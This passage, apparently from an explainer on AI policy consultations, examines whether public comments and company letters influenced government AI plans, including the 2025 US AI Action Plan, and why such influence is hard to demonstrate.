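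Agencies that receive comments on a request for information could at least explain how they used them. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) looked for such explanations after AI consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia. In the American case, NTIA's 2024 request on open-weight models asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, but they found that NTIA's report did not show how the comments had shaped it. Colombia published its final AI roadmap six days after its consultation closed, without marking any changes.

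Australia's interim response did more, linking concerns in the submissions to planned measures, including a temporary group of experts to design safeguards. Aaronson and Moreno still did not class any of the three governments as responsive, but they were judging what governments documented, and NTIA may have relied on letters without saying so. NTIA's decision not to restrict open weights was close to what Meta, Microsoft and others had requested.

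### Mass campaigns

Advocacy groups sometimes ask thousands of supporters to send an agency the same letter. In *Policy Influence*, Devin Judge-Lord describes how Steven Balla and colleagues studied 1,049 such campaigns on 22 EPA rules. The agency cited form letters less often than detailed comments, and its changes to the rules were closer to what the detailed comments requested.

Judge-Lord objects that this comparison splits up a single effort, because the group behind a form letter often sends a technical comment too. Whole coalitions are a better unit to study, so Judge-Lord's team sorted the comments on a sample of rules into 256 coalitions, 102 of them with a single member. The team scored each coalition from −2 to 2 on how far the final rule moved towards its requests.

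Researchers found little evidence that mass campaigns directly made coalitions more successful. Coalitions did better when more members of Congress backed them, but legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions, which run fewer campaigns. The result might understate the effect of campaigns, because groups may launch them when they expect to lose.

Thousands of individuals wrote about copyright in the AI Action Plan docket, many with form letters, but they had no more visible success. The published plan does not mention copyright.

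### The Action Plan beside the letters

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, about four months after comments closed. The IAPP compared the plan with the letters from 755 organisations. The table shows some of those results beside the companies' requests to OSTP.

| Request | Who made it | What the plan did | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Told agencies to weigh a state's AI rules when awarding some funds | Partly |
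| Government ability to test models for national security risks | Anthropic | Gave NIST work on AI evaluations, with no duty on developers | Partly |
| Strict export controls | Anthropic | Made them a top priority | Yes |
| Support for open models | Meta, IBM | Backed open-source and open-weight research | Yes |
| More energy and data centres | Many organisations | Promised grid investment and faster permits | Yes |
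| Keep NIST's risk framework | Many organisations | Kept it, but ordered the removal of some subjects, such as misinformation | Partly |
| Safeguards for high-risk uses | Many organisations | No such safeguards | No |
| A national privacy law | Many organisations | Nothing | No |
| Protection from AI training on copyrighted work | Nearly all individuals | Nothing | No |

Companies seem to have got what they asked for. But the administration had announced its aim of American dominance in AI before it asked for comments, and companies wrote their letters to suit that aim. OpenAI dropped its call for licensing between 2023 and 2025, so the government clearly had some influence on the letters.

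A company's requests can also match the plan because officials already wanted the same things. If a company makes ten requests and the administration favoured six of them from the start, all six could appear in the plan even if nobody read the letter. And a plan that covers everything from school lessons to chip factories will match part of almost any long letter.

Companies also had other ways to reach the White House, including meetings and political donations. If one of these persuaded officials, a company's letter would match the plan without having influenced it. The plan also drew on ideas from outside the docket, since it made action against "woke AI" a priority although few organisations had asked for it.

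What the plan omits is just as hard to interpret. Officials may have read the requests for a privacy law and rejected them, or left them out because such a law would have to pass Congress. Omitting copyright probably suited AI companies, since President Trump said in his speech launching the plan that enforcement should not hold back innovation.

A draft of the plan from before comments closed on 15 March 2025 would be better evidence of influence, as would an unusual request that only one company made and that then appeared in the plan. Colorado's rules on automated decisions come closer to providing such evidence because both drafts are public, and the second adopted the looser standard that the US Chamber of Commerce had backed. But other business groups had wanted a similar limit, and the attorney general's office may have preferred it before any letter arrived.
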